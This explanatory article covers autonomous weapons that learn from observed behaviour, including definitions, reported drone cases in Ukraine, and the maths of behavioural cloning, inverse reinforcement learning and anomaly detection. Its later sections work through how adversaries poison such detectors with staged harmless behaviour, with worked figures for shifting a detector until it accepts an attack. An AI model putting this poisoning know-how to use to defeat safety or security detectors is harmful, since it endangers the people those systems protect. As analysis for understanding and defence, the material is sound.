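# Autonomous weapons that learn from observed behaviour, and how adversaries could exploit them

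## What autonomous weapons are and where machine learning enters them

An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Diplomats negotiating over these weapons in Geneva call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. These weapons are older than modern artificial intelligence, but many newer designs rely on machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of an engineer writing it. If a weapon learns from how people, vehicles and forces behave, the people it observes have some influence over what it learns. An enemy could exploit this, for instance by behaving harmlessly for months so that the system comes to treat the opening moves of an attack as normal.

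### Definition

Striking a target involves identifying what an object is, selecting it as the one to hit, and engaging it by applying force. An autonomous weapon does all three after activation. *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, reproduces the definition negotiators had provisionally agreed on in a Geneva draft. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage a target" without further operator input. The American military's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same words. Article 36 would drop "lethal" from the name "lethal autonomous weapons systems" because lethality is an effect of a weapon and has no bearing on how it finds its target.

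The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, adds the idea of a target profile, a general description of a target's shape, heat, movement or speed that the weapon matches against its sensor data before it strikes. In the ICRC's account, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, nor exactly when and where the strike will happen. For example, someone who launches an anti-tank weapon of this kind over a road does not know which tank it will hit or when. A profile may also match objects its designers did not intend, and Article 36 gives the example of civilian vehicles that resemble the military ones a weapon is meant to hit.

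Autonomous weapons do not require machine learning. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into a target it finds. Its target profile is a radar transmission, so it can destroy radar stations whose positions nobody knew at launch (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*).

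### How it differs from other weapons

A remotely piloted drone sends video to a pilot, who decides what to hit. Software may help with navigation or mark objects on the pilot's screen. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that this help does not make the weapon autonomous, because a person still makes the decision to use force.

A homing missile guides itself over the last stretch, usually towards a target that someone chose beforehand. Many of what the press calls AI drones work the same way. The operator finds and marks a target, and software stays locked on to it for the final seconds even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe,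 a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a Ukrainian drone that lost contact with its operator in November 2025 and still struck a probable Russian tank, which the operator had already selected.

Landmines are harder to keep out of the definition. A mine stays in place until a weight or a magnetic field sets it off, and whoever laid it does not know who or what will trigger it. The 2024 draft excludes mines by name. Article 36 points out that they still fit the draft's wording, but acknowledges that other treaties already deal with them. The exclusion therefore has more to do with which treaties cover mines than with how they work.

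Some software only recommends targets. It produces a list, a person approves or rejects each entry, and a separate weapon carries out the strike.

### The human in, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in this sequence in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot strike until they approve the target. A person is on the loop if the weapon acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene after activation, for example because the drone has no radio or its signal is jammed.

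These are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India notes, and the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how it is used and whether an operator has any chance to intervene. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that "human in the loop" once implied hands-on remote control but now covers cases where someone presses a "go" button with little insight into what the system is doing or why. To address this, the 2024 draft includes weapons that need only nominal human input after activation.

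The two armies fighting in Ukraine also mean different things by control. Ukrainian defence ministry rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. McAuliffe writes that Russian officials stress the power to alter or deactivate a system or to limit the types of target it may engage, and do not insist on a human check before each strike. Many governments and campaigners ask instead for meaningful human control, in which people understand a weapon and can influence it enough to be responsible for each use of force.

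### What armies had fielded by late 2026

In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing activists, reported that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in "some select instances" in conflict zones but had not been widely rolled out (WFTV, 2026). Activists who want a treaty have a reason to stress that the weapons are already here, and a joint statement from Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups did mention growing reports of testing and deployment. Sources that aren't campaigning for a treaty give much the same picture, although few instances are well evidenced.

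Most of the AI in use on the Ukrainian front is last-mile guidance. Ukraine's defence ministry said in August that its units used more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and Focus' *Тотальная война дронов* reports that the operator still makes the final decision on what to strike. According to Hindustan Times, the ministry claimed in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. One Ukrainian firm sells modules, starting at $150, that bolt onto other makers' drones, and says they raise hit rates two to five times. Nobody has published a reliable count of drones with such functions, but McAuliffe judges from the available reports that they make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed.

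The best-documented attack in which software picked the object to hit took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. About six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from a *New York Times* investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage. It was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could view the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack. They believe it was looking for propane tanks. However, these findings come from one side in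 the war, and the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

Experts disagree about how autonomous that drone was. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports a similar view among experts. McAuliffe considers the drone's autonomy less comprehensive, since people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point. Whether the drone meets the ICRC's definition depends on what counts as the target. It does if the target was the tank, but if the target was the petrol station, the drone looks more like a missile with an elaborate seeker.

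The evidence on another Russian drone, the V2U, comes more from the machine itself than from any single attack. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts an operator would need and carried enough computing power to run perception and decision software. CSIS also cites drones selecting targets independently in the field and groups that appeared to coordinate using visual markings. The missing parts are good evidence that nobody was steering, but how the software chose a target is inferred from the computer and from what observers saw the drones do.

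The evidence for Ukraine's own autonomous attacks is thinner, because it comes from a minister describing his own forces. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said that Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA capaces de elegir por sí* reports his claim that the drones struck fuel depots and military equipment and harmed no civilians. He also said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

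New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made an older case public in June 2026. According to HuffPost Greece's retelling, *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovsky said that a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had once launched ten quadcopters, which flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they attacked whatever an AI model found. Piloted drones went to look afterwards, and the unit concluded that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a lorry. No footage of the attack exists, and Kokhanovsky did not oversee it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. McAuliffe adds that some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so it is unclear whether they selected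 any targets.

Some people close to the subject say such weapons do not exist. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* bases this conclusion on more than a dozen interviews, and CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. The disagreement is partly about definitions. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, but describes a drone that independently searches for and identifies its target after an operator guides it to an area. If that drone then strikes without human approval, it is autonomous under the Geneva wording.

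Sudan's drone war has been far deadlier for civilians than any of these tests, and the evidence points to human operators. The UN's political affairs chief counted over 1,100 civilian deaths from drone strikes between January and June 2026, roughly 80 percent of all civilian deaths recorded in that period, according to War on the Rocks' *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi*. A UN fact-finding mission, whose report allAfrica's *Sudan* summarises, estimated that 350 to 2,000 Colombian contractors had come to operate drones and train fighters for the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary side in the war. The mission also verified that loitering munitions were used in strikes it attributes to the army. Not all loitering munitions choose their own targets, so their presence alone does not establish that an attack was autonomous.

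The most prominent reports from the Middle East concern systems that draw up target lists. *+972 Magazine* and the *Guardian* report that the Israeli systems Lavender and The Gospel generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Forces in Libya have used the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as able to single out individuals by facial recognition, but add that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such autonomous modes in combat.

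### Where machine learning comes in

Engineers can write down the frequency and rhythm of a radar pulse, but they cannot do the same for the appearance of a vehicle filmed from a moving drone. In its September tests, Ukraine's defence ministry required drones to lock on to a lightly armoured vehicle from 500 metres away. A list of rules about wheels and turrets would fail when the vehicle was viewed from an unusual angle.

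Developers therefore collect thousands of pictures as training data, and people label each one, say "armoured" or "other". A computer then fits a classifier to the labelled pictures. The classifier is a formula *f*, often with millions of adjustable numbers, that turns a picture *x* into a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1. The computer compares each score with the label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats until the error stops falling. The designers also set a threshold, perhaps 0.9, above which the weapon treats the object as a match. With a lower threshold, the weapon detects more armoured vehicles but also mistakes more buses for them.

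The target profile of such a weapon is effectively the set of all images that would score above the threshold. No one has listed these images or can simply read them off the formula. Specialists could tell from the Zaporizhzhia code which categories of object the drone was meant to attack, but they could not tell from the category names which other objects it would have classified as propane tanks.

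A weapon also needs a policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, such as continuing to search, turning, diving or breaking off. Engineers can write a policy by hand ("dive if the score stays above 0.9 for a full second") or fit one to recorded behaviour, much as they fit a classifier to labelled pictures.

Good test results hold only for conditions like those in the training data. A classifier that learned from summer photographs may do badly once snow covers the road or crews weld cages over their turrets. A change in the mix of traffic is enough to make its alarms less reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier catches 90 percent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. In a test with 100 of each, it raises 92 alarms, 90 of them correct. On a road with 10 armoured vehicles and 990 civilian ones, it raises about 29 alarms, about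 20 of them for civilian vehicles. In UNN's report, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the limit behind such errors. The software, he says, compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

Errors like these can happen by accident, but an adversary can also cause them. Poisoning means influencing the data a system learns from so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants, for instance by adding pictures of armoured vehicles labelled "other". A backdoor is a learned fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, such as a symbol on a vehicle's roof. Evasion means fooling the system with inputs it handles badly, without interfering with its training. For example, a crew might hang netting that breaks up the outline of its vehicle.

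## How a weapon could learn from observed behaviour

A classifier trained on labelled pictures learns what things look like. Engineers can also train a system on what people and vehicles do over time, in three main ways. The system can copy an expert's actions, infer which goals would explain someone's actions, or model routine movement statistically and flag departures from it.

An imaginary checkpoint shows how these differ. An armed sentry post with a camera and a radar overlooks the road to a military base. A white pickup appears 300 metres away, travelling at 60 km/h. Several times a second, the post records the vehicle's type, distance and speed, and it can then wait, switch on a warning light or fire. Nearly all drivers slow down and stop at the barrier, but a very few intend to attack.

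### Copying an expert

In behavioural cloning, a computer fits a policy to recordings of an expert at work. Soldiers would run the post by hand for some months while a recorder stored each observation *o* with the action *a* that the soldier took. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) state the standard formula in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*:

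π̂ = arg max Σ log π(*a* | *o*)

Here π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that a policy π gives to action *a* after observation *o*, and the sum runs over every recorded pair. Training searches for the policy π̂ that maximises this sum, which is the policy that makes the soldiers' recorded actions most probable. The formula has no term for attacks, civilians or a soldier's reasons.

The post might learn from such recordings to wait while a vehicle slows down and to switch on the light if it is still doing 40 km/h at 150 metres. It would also learn habits that made sense only because of what the soldiers knew. Suppose a contractor's white pickups arrive every morning, and the soldiers let them approach fast because they know the drivers. The recordings show the pickups' colour and speed but not that the soldiers know the drivers, so the policy may learn to wait whenever a white pickup approaches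 fast. Rare events cause another problem. If 10,000 recorded approaches include three in which a soldier fired, a policy that never fires still matches the soldiers' decisions on whether to fire in 99.97 percent of them.

People also react late. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They could predict the human's action better from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one. A sentry who fires when a car is 100 metres away may be reacting to something the driver did at 200 metres. A policy fitted only to the current observation would link the shot to whatever was in view when the car was at 100 metres.

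In behavioural cloning, a force's own soldiers supply the actions, which gives some protection because an enemy would need an insider or access to the stored data to change them. An enemy with access to the data may not need to change the actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a simulated driving policy by marking about 2.3 percent of its training images. Outsiders, such as drivers on the road, still supply the observations, so they always have some influence over which situations the soldiers respond to.

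### Why small errors grow, and how DAgger responds

A policy's actions change what it observes next. For example, the cloned policy might switch on the warning light for a car that was slowing down normally, and the startled driver might stop suddenly and reverse. The soldiers never startled a driver this way, so the recordings contain nothing similar, and the policy's next action is little better than a guess.

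Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs in the kind of situation the expert met, and let *T* be the number of steps in the task. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost *J*(π) and the expert's *J*(π\*) satisfy

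*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

The bound grows with the square of *T* because a first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps, with a probability of about ε each time, and may spoil up to *T* steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 30 steps, mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add 0.03 to the expected cost. The bound on the added cost is 0.9, thirty times as much.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

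1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he or she would have done in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat.

At the checkpoint, a soldier would review the recording of the startled driver and label it "wait", and the next version of the policy would learn from that example. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* Its guarantee replaces *T*²ε with *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learned policies reach, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

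For a weapon, the strength of DAgger's guarantee depends heavily on *u*. An expert can recover within seconds from switching on a light too early, so *u* is small and the total penalty for mistakes grows only in proportion to *T*. A shot can't be undone, so *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the guarantee no better than the one for plain cloning. DAgger also requires running the policy while it is still learning and flawed. Developers would have to use a simulator or disable the gun, and neither would show how real drivers behave after the gun fires.

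Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that quadratic growth is avoidable if the computer trains with the logarithmic formula above, applies one rule at every step and can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall grows in proportion to *T*, and querying the expert as DAgger does gives no better guarantee without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks. But soldiers at a checkpoint do not all act alike, and Foster and colleagues find that with inconsistent experts, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable.

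Those results suit choices from a short list, such as wait, warn or fire. Turning a gun towards a moving vehicle involves continuous quantities. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that in such tasks a simple, smooth policy can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the machine is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. The proof considers two machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the expert's recordings. The corrections that steady one machine destabilise the other, so any policy the learner chooses will fail on one of them.

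More varied demonstrations and more complex policies both reduce this problem. Nearly all recent large robot policies predict a chunk of several actions at once and carry out some or all of it before checking the camera again. That works well for a robot arm folding cloth, but a sentry gun that moved for a second without checking its camera could miss the driver's brake lights. Chunking may be unnecessary, since Lazzati and colleagues matched its performance by choosing one action at a time, each based on an observation from a randomly chosen earlier moment.

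### Inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. The reward is a numerical score for how much the observed person wants each outcome. A developer could use the method to learn the priorities of skilled gunners, or to estimate what an approaching driver is trying to do. The basic difficulty is that many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, as *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) showed. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to prefer one action over another.

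Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the ambiguity by giving every possible path a probability. They describe a path ζ by a list of counts *f*(ζ), such as minutes driven, left turns and miles of motorway. Each count has a weight in the list θ, and the reward of the path is the weighted sum θ·*f*(ζ). Where the outcome of each turn is certain, as on a road map, the probability of a path is

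*P*(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·*f*(ζ)) / *Z*(θ)

The divisor *Z*(θ) is the sum of the exponentials for all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally probable, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. The distribution is called "maximum entropy" because, of all the distributions that reproduce the average counts in the data, it favours particular paths the least.

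To find the weights, the computer starts with a guess and calculates the average counts the model predicts. It subtracts these from the averages in the recordings. If real drivers made fewer left turns than predicted, it lowers the weight on left turns. It repeats this process until the two sets of averages agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. When the model was given the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the route it rated most probable shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the one the driver took. Assuming the fastest route gave 72.4 percent, so the gain was modest. The same model can estimate a destination from the part of a trip already driven, which is the ability a weapon designer would want.

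Suppose drivers at the checkpoint can reach the next town in 10 minutes through the barrier or in 14 minutes by a back road, and half of them choose each. The even split means the two routes have equal rewards. If other trips have shown that drivers care about time, the model assigns passing the soldiers the same penalty as four extra minutes of driving. It cannot distinguish a back-road driver who fears soldiers from one who has an expired licence or is carrying explosives. Without the evidence from other trips, even the four-minute estimate would be uncertain, since drivers who cared about neither time nor soldiers would also split evenly.

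The white pickup is a harder case of the same problem. The system would compare how well each goal on its list, such as "stop at the barrier" or "ram the barrier", explains the approach so far. An attacker who slows down like everyone else looks the same as a baker until the last few metres. A driver whose brakes have failed looks like an attacker, and unless the designers have listed brake failure as an explanation, the system has to attribute the speed to something the driver wants.

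The people a system observes can corrupt what it learns, so the risk depends on who they are. Taxi drivers are civilians with no reason to mislead a researcher, and a force's own gunners are under its command. But a model of hostile intentions needs examples of hostile behaviour, and the enemy decides which behaviour to show.

### Learning what is normal

A system can do without experts and goals altogether. It can record how vehicles usually move, fit a probability *p*(*x*) to each pattern of movement *x*, and flag a pattern if

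−log *p*(*x*) > τ

The left side grows as a pattern becomes rarer, and the designers choose the threshold τ. At the checkpoint, *x* might combine a vehicle's speed at 300, 200 and 100 metres with the time of day. The model would learn that most vehicles slow from 60 to 20 km/h over that distance, and it would flag a pickup still travelling at 60 km/h at 100 metres.

Ziebart and colleagues did not build an alarm, but their model also assigns probabilities to whole routes. The taxi trips had an average log-probability of −6.85, which corresponds to about one in a thousand. These were ordinary journeys, each improbable only because a city offers so many ordinary ways to drive. A designer therefore has to set the alarm's threshold from the scores that routine traffic receives, rather than pick a probability that sounds small.

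Even a well-chosen threshold produces regular errors. If it flags one routine approach in a thousand and a thousand vehicles pass each day, the post will flag an innocent driver about once a day. That driver may be in an ambulance or a wedding convoy, or may still be learning to drive. The post won't flag an attacker who slows down at the usual place. Errors also depend on what the designers choose to measure. If they leave out the time of day, a lorry at three in the morning looks as routine as one at noon.

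The formula measures how rare a driver's behaviour is, not how dangerous it is. A designer who connects the flag directly to the gun is assuming that unusual drivers are hostile. Using the flag to alert a soldier requires a much weaker assumption, but the soldier then has to judge whether the driver is a threat.

Everyone on the road supplies data for such a model, including civilians and the enemy. Usually nobody labels the recordings, so no soldier has to approve an example before it counts as normal. An outsider can add to the data just by driving past, without a password or an accomplice, so staged harmless behaviour is a particular concern for models of this kind.

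### Frozen models, periodic retraining and learning in the field

How long an outsider can influence a system depends on when its learning stops. A frozen model no longer changes once it is in use, so testers can examine the same version that soldiers will rely on, and nothing an enemy does after the freeze can alter it. However, it also cannot adapt when the road changes. If engineers narrow the approach and traffic slows, a frozen model of normal speeds will be wrong until someone replaces it.

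With periodic retraining, the version in use stays fixed while its operators collect new data. Developers then train a new version, test it and deploy it. An enemy can influence the data collected between releases, but people can inspect that data before it affects the weapon.

A system that learns in the field updates itself during operations. In the simplest case it adjusts its estimate of normal speed after every vehicle:

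new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest speed

The number α sets how quickly it adapts. If α is 0.02, earlier traffic loses half its weight in the estimate after about 35 vehicles. The post would adjust to the narrower road within hours, and just as quickly to a column of vehicles that an enemy sent past. Learning also makes testing harder. In a 2016 essay republished by OxPol, a University of Oxford politics blog, the author worried that nobody could adequately verify learning weapons because they would keep changing, and that an enemy could feed them false sensor data.

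### What armies have documented

The best-documented military case is the US Army's Maven Smart System, software that helps people make decisions and is retrained periodically. It gathers images and other sensor data, marks possible targets and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) uses interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors to describe how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. Work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match regular exercises. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had performed less well as the weather changed. It still worked, but the developers used the soldiers' reports to improve it across different conditions.

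Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, described the same schedule at a conference in August 2024. "Every 90 days, they're testing those algorithms, and they change them," he said, according to MeriTalk (2024). He added that the military then asks technology companies to "retool" them. Cogbill presented each cycle as a new baseline for measuring improvement. Such schedules are sometimes needed because a model has decayed, but he did not say that Maven's models stop working after 90 days. He also said that a human always had to be in the loop.

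*18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, published by AFCEA, which hosted the conference, adds his account of the feedback. When the software identifies something as a tank, an analyst confirms the call while colleagues watch, and the corps passes the result back. By this account, Maven learns what objects look like, and American analysts correct it. An enemy can still change what the sensors see, for example by disguising a tank, but does not supply the corrections.

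Military writing describes learning in the field mainly as an aim. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory imagine networks of machines for which the behaviour and intentions of friendly soldiers, enemies and civilians "will have to be continually learned and inferred". They describe a future force whose munitions they assume people will control, and they acknowledge that the AI of the time was far from able to operate intelligently in such conditions. A more recent U.S. Army article, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, reports a workshop on models that units could tailor to particular missions, but these would help commanders make decisions, not steer weapons.

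Kott and Stump expect enemies to plant misleading examples, but their proposal that battlefield machines learn from very few examples could make this easier. Machines would have to learn this way because tactics change quickly and examples are scarce. In ordinary deep learning, each example changes a model only slightly, so the model needs a great many. If a machine can learn a new tactic from a handful of observations, an enemy could mislead it by staging only a few.

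The accounts of Maven and of the Russian and Ukrainian drones don't describe a policy cloned from soldiers, a reward inferred from an enemy's movements, or a model of normal traffic that triggers a strike. All three may still be only proposals for weapons, but the accounts are weak evidence that no army uses them, because armies rarely publish how they train their software.

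## Training an enemy's system with harmless behaviour

An adversary who knows that a system learns from what it observes can stage harmless behaviour to train it. At the imaginary checkpoint, an armed group might send a pickup towards the barrier at 60 km/h every morning for three months. Each time, the driver brakes hard at the last moment, shows valid papers and drives on. By then the post treats a fast pickup as routine, so the group can attack with one that doesn't brake.

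### What a benign demonstration is

A benign demonstration is harmless behaviour that an adversary stages to teach a watching system the wrong lesson. The armed group never touches the post's computer, its sensors or its stored data. The recordings are accurate, and so are any labels someone adds to mark each approach as "attack" or "no attack". Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, compare this kind of access to a file permission that lets the attacker append data but not rewrite what is already there. Computer security has the same weakness. Malware researchers collect training examples from public websites and decoy computers, and *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that attackers can leave examples there.

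The error comes from assuming that the future will resemble the past. Kloft and Laskov note that most machine learning theory is based on the assumption that the training examples and the later ones come from the same fixed source. If the post has recorded 500 fast approaches and no attack, a standard estimate called Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary harmless approach to the record, which puts the chance that the next fast approach is an attack at 1 in 502. This method is sensible for events that no one controls, such as rain, but the group that staged the 500 approaches also decides whether the next one is an attack.

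All three ways of learning from behaviour are vulnerable to this. A model of normal traffic comes to classify fast approaches as normal. A system that infers goals learns that fast drivers want to reach the barrier and stop. Behavioural cloning copies the soldiers, who correctly hold their fire each time, so the policy learns to hold fire when a vehicle approaches fast.

Benign demonstrations are a form of clean-label poisoning, although many clean-label attacks alter the example, for instance by changing pixels in a correctly labelled picture. *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Bhargava and Clifton, 2019) describes something close to the behavioural version, in which attackers inject "carefully crafted benign samples" until a detector accepts the real attack. The contractor's fast white pickups could mislead the post in the same way by accident. The two cases differ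 only in the driver's intention, which the recordings don't show.

### Two aims

An adversary may want the system to ignore a real threat, as in the story of the pickup, or to classify harmless people as a threat. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers both outcomes, in which the model either treats the attacker's behaviour as normal or flags benign patterns.

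An attacker can make a system useless by causing false alarms. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes doing this to a filter called SpamBayes while controlling only 1 percent of its training messages. A more focused attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. A user whose filter blocks real mail will probably switch it off. Soldiers might also switch off a sentry post that keeps raising false alarms, but if the post fires automatically, it may kill an innocent driver before they do, and an enemy might want that death for propaganda.

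An enemy can cause false alarms with completely ordinary driving. Suppose drivers pass the 100-metre mark at an average of 20 km/h, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, and the post flags anyone more than three standard deviations from the average. If speeds follow a bell curve, it flags about 3 drivers in a thousand. The enemy then doubles the traffic by adding vehicles that all travel at exactly 20 km/h. The average stays the same, but the post's calculated standard deviation falls to about 3.5 km/h. The range of accepted speeds shrinks from 5–35 km/h to about 9–31 km/h, and the post flags about 34 in a thousand of the other drivers.

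The enemy could also use white pickups in several real attacks, so that the system learns to associate every white pickup with danger. The recordings would again be accurate, but this would not be a benign demonstration because the behaviour would be harmful.

### Early work on poisoned detectors

Researchers first worked out the theory for computer networks. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considered programs that model normal network traffic and flag departures from it. It distinguished poisoning, which it called a causative attack, from attacks that only probe a finished system. It also warned that if a program keeps learning, gradual poisoning may be hard to detect.

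The model detector draws a ball of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything inside the ball as normal. To guard against arbitrary data, it retrains by adding only events it has already classified as normal. The attacker's best move is to place events at the edge of the ball, on the side nearest the behaviour he eventually wants the detector to accept. The average moves towards them and the ball moves with it, so he can place the next events further out.

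Patience reduces the number of events an attacker needs. If the attacker supplies all the data and wants to move the ball by *D* radii over *T* rounds of training, Barreno and colleagues show that he needs at least

((*T* − 1) / (*T* − *D*))^(*T* − 1)

events. To move it by three radii, he needs at least 27 events in four rounds but only about 10 in ten rounds. For a system that retrains every 90 days, ten rounds would take about two and a half years. Honest data makes the task much harder. If the detector starts with 1,000 honest examples and never discards any, the minimum for three radii is about 19,000 events.

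*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested gradual poisoning on data from a real network. The data came from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 junctions, and gave the average traffic on 54 links for each five-minute period. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the variation. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four strongest patterns, and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic didn't fit them.

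The attacker in the study wanted to flood one route through the network without triggering the detector. During the week before the attack, he added junk traffic to that route, mostly when it was already busy. The detector learned that traffic on the route varies a lot, so a flood looked like normal variation. With clean training data, the detector missed 4 percent of floods. Adding an average of 4 percent to the traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10 percent raised it to 24 percent.

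In a slower version called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased traffic by 5 percent from week to week over three weeks. The flood then had a 50 percent chance of escaping detection. Having the detector learn more than four patterns didn't help. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated further attacks of this kind and developed a defence.

This attack is not quite a benign demonstration, because the attacker must control one junction to send the junk. However, the junk does no damage and is measured accurately. At a checkpoint, an enemy could vary the traffic without breaking into anything. If it sent no lorries on some days and six on others, a column of ten would stand out less.

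### A detector that follows the enemy

A much simpler detector shows how gradual poisoning can run out of control. It describes each event with one number *x* and keeps a running mean *m*, which starts at 0. It flags any event more than 10 from *m*, and it learns only from events it doesn't flag, using the rule

new *m* = *m* + 0.01 × (*x* − *m*)

Ordinary events are all at 0. The enemy places every staged event at *m* + 10, the furthest point the detector will accept. Each staged event raises *m* by 0.1, and each ordinary event lowers it by 0.01 × *m*, which is small at first and grows as *m* rises.

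Let *s* be the share of events that the enemy stages, mixed at random with the ordinary ones. On average, *m* stops rising when the two effects balance:

0.1 × *s* = 0.01 × *m* × (1 − *s*), so *m* = 10 × *s* / (1 − *s*)

If the enemy stages 40 percent of events, *m* levels off near 6.7. The detector still accepts ordinary events, but it also accepts anything up to 16.7, including some behaviour it would have flagged at the start. An enemy whose real attack is at 15 only needs *m* to reach 5, which takes about 230 events, roughly 92 of them staged.

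At 60 percent, *m* passes 10 after about 275 events. Ordinary events, still at 0, are then more than 10 away, so the detector flags them and stops learning from them. Because they no longer pull *m* back, it does not settle at 15, the balance the formula gives. It rises by 0.06 per event on average and reaches 50 after about 670 more events. The detector then accepts an attack at 50 and flags every ordinary event, so the enemy has achieved both aims.

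| Share of events staged | Where *m* settles | Highest value then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 60% | It keeps rising | No limit |

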